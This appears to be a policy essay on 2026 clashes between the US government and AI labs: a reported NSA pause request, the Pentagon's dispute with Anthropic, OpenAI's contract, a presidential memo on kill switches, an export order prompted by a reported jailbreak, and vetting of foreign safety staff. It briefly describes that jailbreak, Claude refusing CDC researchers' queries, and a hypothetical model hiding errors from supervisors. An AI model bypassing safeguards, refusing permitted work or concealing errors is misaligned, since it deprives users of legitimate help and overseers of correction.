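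The government could also clear a panel of outside experts, as it did for Skipjack, to read the attack and report whether the official warnings matched it. The panel would be more useful if it could also ask what else the companies had found, since the Skipjack panel reported on the cipher but did not examine the escrow system. Members of Congress can also request classified briefings. Two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked on 30 November for one with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials.

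### The reported request to pause

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that in the weeks before its announcement, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Lausson's *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (2026). Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

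A request to pause this research would go further than the 1981 scheme, under which researchers could do whatever work they liked and the NSA asked only to see it before publication. The case for a pause would be that others could steal a devastating attack once a team had found it, and a company can't know in advance which experiment will produce one. But a pause would also stop the companies from looking for weaknesses in the post-quantum systems that the government was telling everyone to adopt.

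When Inman asked for restraint, hundreds of people could ignore him and continue their research. In 2026 the NSA could get most of what it wanted by persuading two companies. University cryptographers could still publish whatever they discovered, but they couldn't run Anthropic's unreleased models and had no part in deciding whether research with those models should continue.

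## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

The NSA reportedly requested a pause in cryptography research but, as far as outsiders know, did not order one. Nine months earlier, the Pentagon had threatened to punish Anthropic unless it dropped its last limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic kept the limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. One of the limits was based on Anthropic's own tests of what Claude could do reliably, so the dispute shows what can happen when a developer's safety judgement conflicts with the demands of a customer that also has the powers of a government.

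### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon also made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

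National-security agencies used special versions of Claude called Claude Gov. The terms allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a person's control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. A safety researcher at the company who suspected a forbidden use couldn't have checked.

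In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Despite training and testing, Anthropic was not convinced that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Claude might also collect more about Americans than its user intended when used for surveillance, and Amodei thought existing law hadn't anticipated what AI made possible.

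Anthropic's two objections depend on safety research to different degrees. The company said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better models might remove. It also called mass surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, which a more reliable model would only make worse.

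### The ultimatum

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over his department.

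He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied the "supply chain risk" label to an American company. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

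Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court decided whether it would have worked. The regulations on priority orders let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude to the military without these limits. Officials could have replied that they wanted the same model under a different contract. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have been harder to defend. Anthropic's researchers would have had to do that work, though they could have resigned, because the act binds the company and not its employees.

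Amodei refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal notice that reached Anthropic on 4 March was much narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says it covered only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

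Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Amodei had offered to keep supplying them at nominal cost during the changeover, so that troops wouldn't lose a tool in the middle of combat. The offer was responsible, but it meant that Anthropic's refusal of the new terms didn't immediately withdraw its models from the war.

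### Who should decide what the military may do?

Michael argued on CNBC in November that a company whose terms forbid weapons development can't belong to a weapons supply chain. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he says it can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations, because officials, unlike the company, answer to the public.

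A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that it won't refuse an instruction during a battle. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms. In Lin's milder account of the refusals, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

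Anthropic replied that the military makes operational decisions, and that the company's two exceptions concerned broad types of use, which it wanted to settle in advance. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the government's evidence. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

"Veto" describes a contract term poorly when the buyer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. The word fits better once a model is part of systems that would take months to replace, because a refusal could then leave soldiers without a tool they need. That risk is a strong reason to choose a supplier with fewer conditions, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier it leaves.

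An "all lawful uses" clause also lets the Pentagon use a model for any legal task, even one the model can't do reliably. A safety researcher who discovers such a use can't point to a breach of contract, so she has to persuade the Pentagon to apply its own testing rules.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Lin ruled on the San Francisco case on 27 August. The government's justification for its three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them. Officials had backed away from their claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that they couldn't trust a company that had become increasingly hostile in the press. Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic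 for its speech, denied it due process and misused the law on supply chain risks.

The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao considered the Pentagon's fear reasonable even if Anthropic meant no harm. They also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

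| | Law behind the first designation | Law behind the second |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
| Outcome | Struck down, with a permanent injunction | Upheld 2–1 |

The second ruling matters most to safety researchers because of how the majority read the word "manipulate". The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the judges took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer manipulates a model by training it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that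 the court relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates to the software.

Safety researchers routinely train models to refuse certain requests. Under the ruling, the government can now treat that training as a security risk if it might interfere with military operations. Anthropic objects that the ruling could apply to every government contractor, and it could certainly apply to every company that trains its own models. But the law only lets the Pentagon exclude a product, not order Anthropic's researchers to train Claude differently.

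Anthropic's safety argument may also have hurt the company. Amodei had said that Claude was too unreliable for some uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Rao suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability gave the Pentagon good reason to be wary of Anthropic. A safety team that reports what its model can't do may give a hostile customer evidence against the company.

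On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

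The punishment didn't ruin the company. In March Anthropic had warned the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. When it went public in November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion. It could afford to lose the Pentagon's business because it had so many other customers. The same refusal would cost a laboratory that depended on defense contracts much more, and a nationalized laboratory would have no other customers.

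### What employees did

As the deadline approached, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their executives to refuse the same two uses and accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March in the best-known departure, saying that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation than OpenAI gave them. On 13 March, Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic "in their personal capacities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

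It is hard to show that any of this changed the outcome. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, despite the letter. It tightened the agreement's language on surveillance three days later, after criticism from staff, customers and the public, but nobody has shown how much the staff's criticism mattered. Kalinowski resigned after that change, so her departure can't have caused it. In court, the employees' brief was one of many. The appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation, and Lin ruled for Anthropic mainly because of what officials had said and done.

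The employees showed that staff at competing companies could organize around a safety limit within days. They could do so because newspapers had reported the disputed terms, and they didn't need a clearance to discuss them. If the Pentagon had classified those terms, employees at Google probably wouldn't have known what to protest. If the government had merged the laboratories, there would have been no rival staff to support Anthropic's position.

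The dispute may also have made people more cautious. Lin listed among the undisputed facts that the government's actions had chilled speech. Amodei apologized on 5 March for the tone of a leaked internal post. The government had cited Anthropic's public criticism as a reason not to trust it, which gives laboratories that want military contracts another reason to keep their researchers quiet.

### OpenAI's agreement

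OpenAI announced three "red lines". Two closely resembled Anthropic's, barring mass domestic surveillance and the directing of autonomous weapons, and the third barred high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had rejected. The contract language in its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic turned down.

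The limit on weapons in OpenAI's contract depends heavily on the government's own rules. It bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". OpenAI says the contract locks in the laws and policies of February 2026, even if the government later changes them. The published passage names the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to policy without giving a date, so the Pentagon could argue that a new policy changes the limit.

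The amendment of 2 March was firmer on surveillance. It bars the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. But the amendment still begins with "consistent with applicable laws", and words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave it arguable whether the ban covers data that an agency collects by accident.

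OpenAI relied more on technical control than on this wording. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons. OpenAI would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections around a model, and would update the classifiers that screen for forbidden uses. It also promised to keep "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". On paper, this gave OpenAI's safety staff much more oversight than their counterparts at Anthropic, which couldn't see how the military used Claude Gov.

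It is less clear how much influence the researchers would have. OpenAI didn't say how many of them would take part, what they would see or whether they could stop a use they considered unsafe. If they found a violation, OpenAI's executives would decide whether to end the contract. The researchers would also depend on the Pentagon for their clearances. They could be very useful if the Pentagon wanted to use the models safely, but still have little power to make it do so.

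While defending the agreement on X that weekend, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about nationalization. He replied that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course. The main safeguard in OpenAI's contract is that a separate company runs the filters and can withdraw. A government laboratory would lack that safeguard unless Congress created an independent body to do the same job.

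### A presidential rule against kill switches

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June to replace a 2024 Biden memorandum, extended the Pentagon's position to the other national-security agencies. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that soldiers depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

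The grammar leaves some doubt about whether a company could get approval to disable a system, or only to modify it. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies prior approval to all these actions. That is the more sensible reading, because the government would presumably want a supplier to be able to shut down a malfunctioning system when asked.

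Suppose a researcher discovers that a model already in military use conceals its errors from its supervisors. Under an ordinary commercial contract, her company could restrict the model immediately and explain later, but under the memorandum it would have to persuade the agency first. The model could stay in use while officials considered her evidence. The memorandum doesn't define a "material" change, so even a small repair might need approval if it altered how the model behaved. Sandia's engineers were in much the same position with weapons already in service.

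The rule has a good justification. Soldiers could die if a company switched off a system during an operation, and a hacker or a disgruntled employee might exploit the same switch. Requiring approval would also make it harder for a company's leaders to build a hidden loyalty into a military model, one of the dangers Forethought associates with a centralized project. But the rule has no emergency exception for urgent safety repairs, which it treats the same way as secret attacks.

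It also seems to affect OpenAI's arrangement more than Anthropic's. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov after deployment, so it couldn't have disabled the model. OpenAI had promised to run and update its own classifiers, and a classifier that blocks a military request could be described as preventing the system's use. An agency could resolve this conflict by approving OpenAI's safeguards in advance, but OpenAI's "full discretion" would then depend on that approval.

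To enforce this, the memorandum says agency heads must seek, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing. One objection probably wouldn't amount to a pattern, but if a safety team persuaded its company to resist several times, the company might lose every national-security contract it had. Managers would therefore have more reason to ask the team whether each objection was worth making. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes such penalties as the government's way of gaining leverage over companies whose models it can't build itself.

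Other provisions could work for or against a worried insider:

| Provision | How it could help her | How it could hurt her |
|---|---|---|
| Systems must be reliable, steerable and controllable | She can argue that a model that evades monitoring fails the government's own standard | Officials decide whether it does |
| Agencies must be able to take on models from several suppliers quickly | They can replace a faulty model sooner | They can also replace a company that objects |
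| A classified annex on sensitive issues | It might include strict safety tests | She may be unable to read the rules or discuss them |
| Help with vetting staff at willing companies | It could keep out spies and make clearances easier to get | It gives officials more influence over who works on a model |
| A reserve of AI experts from outside government | They could check her warning independently | The government chooses them and decides when to consult them |

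The requirement for controllable systems is probably her best argument. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A model that hides its errors would undermine that ability. The memorandum also directs agencies to develop standard testing methods and fund research into reliability. But it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so she couldn't sue an agency that ignored her evidence. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, makes a similar complaint that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties.

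### After the memorandum

The deadlines have passed. Hegseth had until 3 September to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and the update could also affect what OpenAI's contract forbids. The classified annex was due the same day. Agencies had until 3 October to set up the partnerships that include help with vetting, submit their testing methods for review and "initiate efforts" toward the reserve of experts. They could meet that last requirement without recruiting anyone. Outsiders can't check what the annex requires, and agencies may classify the testing methods too.

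The most visible enforcement has been against Anthropic, under the March designation rather than the memorandum. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon had set a deadline of 30 September for ending all work involving the company. In November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain. But officials have treated Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, differently. Michael told CNBC in May that it was "a separate national security moment", and Lin noted in August that the government was discussing work with the company on Mythos in several sensitive areas. The government still wanted a capability it couldn't easily get elsewhere, and that probably gave Anthropic more bargaining power than its safety argument did.

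## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, even inside the company. This went further than the Pentagon, which had punished Anthropic by refusing to do business with it. The order lasted 18 days and is the most direct evidence so far of how a government might use nationality to decide which researchers keep access to a frontier model.

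### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was mostly for vetted organizations, according to DW. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered it to suspend all use of both models by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Technically, the letter imposed a license requirement, which amounted to a ban until the department granted licenses. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says Anthropic now needed a license to send the models to any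 country or release them to any foreign person, even one in the United States. Commerce can impose such a requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia in 2022, so researchers had no draft rule to comment on.

Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening but kept its older models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

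The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable for hacking. By the company's account, the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In a demonstration, the model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

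Anthropic also argued that the government was applying an impossible standard, because no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. A narrow jailbreak gets some forbidden information in specific circumstances, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, and it relied on monitoring to catch attacks when that happened.

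Nearly everything known about the alleged jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look trivial. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence, but they may have had other evidence they didn't share. The company also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it didn't say in its statement that officials had confirmed this. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair process based on technical facts.

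Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Anthropic said it could give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes them as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring both models the next day.

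Anthropic made several promises in return. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing these and future models. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic also agreed to install new classifiers to block hacking requests, let officials evaluate models before release, and put resources into joint safety research. These commitments may have given Anthropic's safety researchers more contact with officials, but the company accepted the terms while its two newest products were subject to the order.

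### What is known about staff access

Just Security writes that Anthropic stopped its foreign-person employees from using the two models, but doesn't say how it knows this. When the order came out, CNN's Gold wrote in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that many foreign nationals at the company would "not be able to touch those models", but she was describing what the order required.

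It isn't publicly known how many employees lost access or how many of them worked on safety. The order didn't bar American staff from using the models internally, but Anthropic hasn't said whether they continued to. It's also unclear whether the company sought licenses for individual employees, and whether foreign staff who could no longer query the models could still read the models' logs and training code.

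The ban could have hindered safety work just as Anthropic was preparing new classifiers to resolve the dispute over Fable's safeguards. If any of the people who had designed or tested those safeguards were foreign persons, they couldn't run the model while their colleagues tried to improve its protection. They could still study older models such as Opus 4.8, because the order covered only two models.

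Outside researchers of every nationality, including Americans at universities, lost all access to Fable 5. Americans at Anthropic could legally continue examining it. On its face, the order also covered the British institute's testers, since it applied to every country.

The shutdown for customers probably shortened the ban. Anthropic said Fable had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company planned to go public later that year. An order aimed only at Anthropic's foreign employees would have caused much less disruption, so officials would have faced less pressure to withdraw it.

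The administration had already considered barring foreign employees at all US laboratories from frontier models, according to a report by The Information cited in Just Security, but left the rule out of the June executive order on AI because companies objected. A source told Gold that the idea came up in early discussions but never reached a draft. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, but they agree that the proposal existed and failed.

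### Who counts as a "foreign person"

Press accounts used looser terms than the law does. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's "non-citizen employees", which would include green card holders. Just Security's account uses the term "foreign person", which export law defines to exclude permanent residents and protected refugees. If the letter followed that definition, a researcher with a green card could have kept working. Anthropic's statement probably added to the confusion because it used "foreign national", which most readers would take to mean any non-citizen.

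The best-known statistics measure place of birth, which does not determine whether someone is a foreign person. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. This does not mean that a ban on foreign persons would remove 70% of them, because the figure includes American citizens, such as someone born in Shanghai who was later naturalized or someone born in Ohio who studied at Oxford.

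The figure also isn't specific to safety researchers, and it is more than three years old. In a newer count, MacroPolo, which tracks where AI researchers study and work, found that 38% of those publishing at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had done their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. This shows how international the field is, but not the researchers' citizenship or where they work.

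Employers can also exclude more people than export law requires. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and asylees because it wrongly believed export law required this. SpaceX denied discriminating, and the department dropped the case in 2025. A laboratory that hurriedly cut off every non-citizen's access to a model could exclude people whom the law allowed to keep it, and might break employment law.

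### Controlling what a model writes

Export rules can apply to some of a model's answers even without an order against that model. If a researcher on a work visa asks an unreleased model how to make jet engine parts, and the answer contains export-controlled technology, that answer is a deemed export to her country, even if she and the computer are both in California.

For this purpose, a foreign national's country is the one where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian. The separate rules for weapons technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter and also count earlier citizenships.

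The June order controlled the model itself, regardless of what it wrote, so a foreign person needed a license even to have Fable proofread an email. Under the usual rules, she could use the model without a license as long as it never gave her controlled information, but nobody can be sure in advance what it will write.

Aerospace companies, chipmakers and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades through technology control plans, which are written procedures that determine who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Under Commerce Department guidance, a plan should include management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Most employees can work normally, while the company isolates the few tasks that need a license.

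Just Security argues that AI laboratories should adopt such plans but adapt them to record what employees ask a model and what it answers. An aerospace company can record who opened a file, but a model can write controlled information that was never in any file. Logging these exchanges would help to catch a thief and to show officials what had gone wrong. It would also let managers see exactly which weaknesses a safety researcher was investigating, so a laboratory would need rules about who could read the logs.

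### Vetting by risk

The June order treated everyone in a legal category alike. Just Security would instead examine people according to how much harm they could do with the access they have:

| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Check her legal status and government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for help with weapons or hacking | Also review her substantive contacts with countries of concern |
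| Move a model's raw weights or disable its safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks |

The contacts review has a precedent in an ITAR rule that lets approved foreign companies share controlled data with employees from third countries after screening them. The companies look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other signs that the employee might pass the data on. Nationality alone does not decide whether an employee gets access. For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security proposes using the government's guidelines for security clearances.

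The Security Level 5 Task Force has proposed a similar approach in its SL5 Standard for AI Security, which includes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. SL5 is the highest level on a scale from the research organization RAND and means protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. So even a plan designed to resist the strongest attackers doesn't have to require the same vetting for everyone.

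The main argument for this approach is that it focuses scrutiny on people who could do serious damage, including citizens. A ban on foreign persons would exclude a visa holder who only runs experiments on old models, but not an American who can copy the weights of the newest one. It would also give foreign laboratories a chance to hire the people it excluded. Just Security points out that China recruits researchers, including some with no previous ties to the country.

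Graded vetting would still be difficult for some researchers. Someone who calls her parents in Beijing every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, as does almost anyone with family there. If reviewers disqualified researchers for such contact, their individual decisions would recreate much of the nationality ban. Just Security recommends that reviewers consider a person's conduct, but conduct is hard to separate from family when the fear is that a government could pressure relatives.

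California law requires employers that commission certain kinds of background investigation to tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks on foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

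Just Security suggests two ways around this. The government could provide the vetting help offered in Trump's June memorandum by keeping the sensitive information and sending the laboratory only a recommendation. Congress could also override the relevant parts of state law for a few sensitive jobs. Both would make vetting easier for companies but could leave a researcher worse off than someone who loses a security clearance, who normally receives reasons and a chance to reply. She might lose access because of a file that neither she nor her manager had read. If she had publicly criticized the government, she could not know whether that was why. A right to have an independent official read the file and hear her reply would reduce this danger without revealing everything to her employer.

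### Chinese nationals and weapons tests

Safety researchers would fall into the stricter groups more often than most of their colleagues. Testing whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon requires trying to get it to do so, often using an internal version with fewer restrictions than the public one. If the model complies, its output may contain the kind of information that export rules control.

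Some foreign researchers could work without a license under existing exceptions that allow the release of certain technology to nationals of partner countries. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so a laboratory would have to apply for a separate license for each one. The application would include the researcher's résumé, which officials would examine for the risk of the technology reaching someone else. The researcher could not do the controlled work until officials decided.

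The weapons rules are stricter still, because government policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. A laboratory can't always know before a test whether the model's answer will fall under the ordinary export rules or the weapons rules. Just Security therefore expects that laboratories may have to exclude Chinese nationals from work intended to produce weapons-related answers, such as some chemical and biological tests, while letting them use the models for other purposes.

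That would be much narrower than the June order. A Chinese researcher could keep studying how a model represents its goals, or whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. But a specialist in biological risks might have to change fields, and colleagues outside the permitted group couldn't check the raw results. The remaining testers could publish a score without the dangerous details, but others would have to rely on the testers' own judgement of how well they had run the test.

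### The case for keeping foreign staff out

The best argument for a simple ban is that vetting sometimes fails and a company can't recall a stolen model. A foreign government could also threaten a researcher's family after she has passed every check. Excluding whole groups is crude, but a laboratory can do it in one evening without knowing anyone's intentions. Theft is a real danger. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

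Weak security strengthens this argument. The unverified report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third security level, which is meant to resist criminal groups and employees who try to steal a model. A laboratory below that level might not stop a determined insider, and one at that level might still be vulnerable to a serious operation by a foreign intelligence service, a threat the two higher levels address.

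Officials have also cited the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss research, strategy and dealings with the government. Prosecutors allege that the engineer planted the recorder and had no authority to use the room or attend meetings there.

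A prosecutor told the court that investigators later found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. Prosecutors said in a 23 November filing that he was often in contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while making the recordings, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

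The engineer is charged only with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors said in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, though they also say he had trade-secret material on his computer. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Judge Alex Tse said when he ordered the engineer's release on bond on 24 November, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

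Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed "the lengths that people will go" to overtake the United States. Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. Even if every allegation is true, the case doesn't show that restricting access to models would have helped. A recorder behind a television captures what people say in the room, whether or not the person who planted it can use a model. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Locking executive rooms and checking them for devices would protect against eavesdroppers of any nationality.

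### One team under three rules

Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety researchers, of whom 45 are citizens, 25 are permanent residents and 30 hold work visas. These numbers are invented, because AI companies don't publish such figures. If CSET's 70% applied to the team, 70 of the researchers would have been born or educated abroad. Only 55 are non-citizens, so at least 15 of those 70 would be citizens.

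An order like the one in June would let the 45 citizens and 25 permanent residents keep their access, a total of 70. The 30 visa holders would lose theirs until the Commerce Department approved each person's license. If it eventually approved 20 of them, 90 people would have access.

If the government classified the work and every citizen passed the vetting, 45 researchers could stay, plus any non-citizens granted a rare exception. Fewer could work on the first day, because citizens without a clearance would have to wait for one or for temporary access.

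Graded vetting depends on people's jobs as well as their backgrounds. Suppose a project has 100 safety researchers. Sixty do ordinary work and pass the basic checks, 30 query unreleased models or run dangerous tests, and 10 can move weights or disable safeguards. Among the 30 are four Chinese nationals on visas who run weapons-related tests and have to move to other work. Reviewers then reject three of the remaining 26 and two of the 10 with the most sensitive access. Nine people lose their current access but could still do ordinary safety work, and the other 91 keep theirs.

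The totals don't show whether the laboratory would lose knowledge it couldn't replace. Suppose that only three of the 100 team members understand a particular safeguard, and that they are a random sample of the team. If *L* people lose access, the chance that all three are among them is (*L*/100) × ((*L* − 1)/99) × ((*L* − 2)/98).

| Rule | Keep their current access | Lose it | Chance of losing all three experts |
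|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule, before any licenses | 70 | 30 | 2.5% |
| Citizens only, if all pass vetting | 45 | 55 | 16% |
| Graded vetting | 91 | 9 | 0.05% |

A real team might be at greater risk than this, because people who work closely together often have similar backgrounds. If the three experts all came from the same foreign university and still held work visas, either nationality rule would remove all of them.

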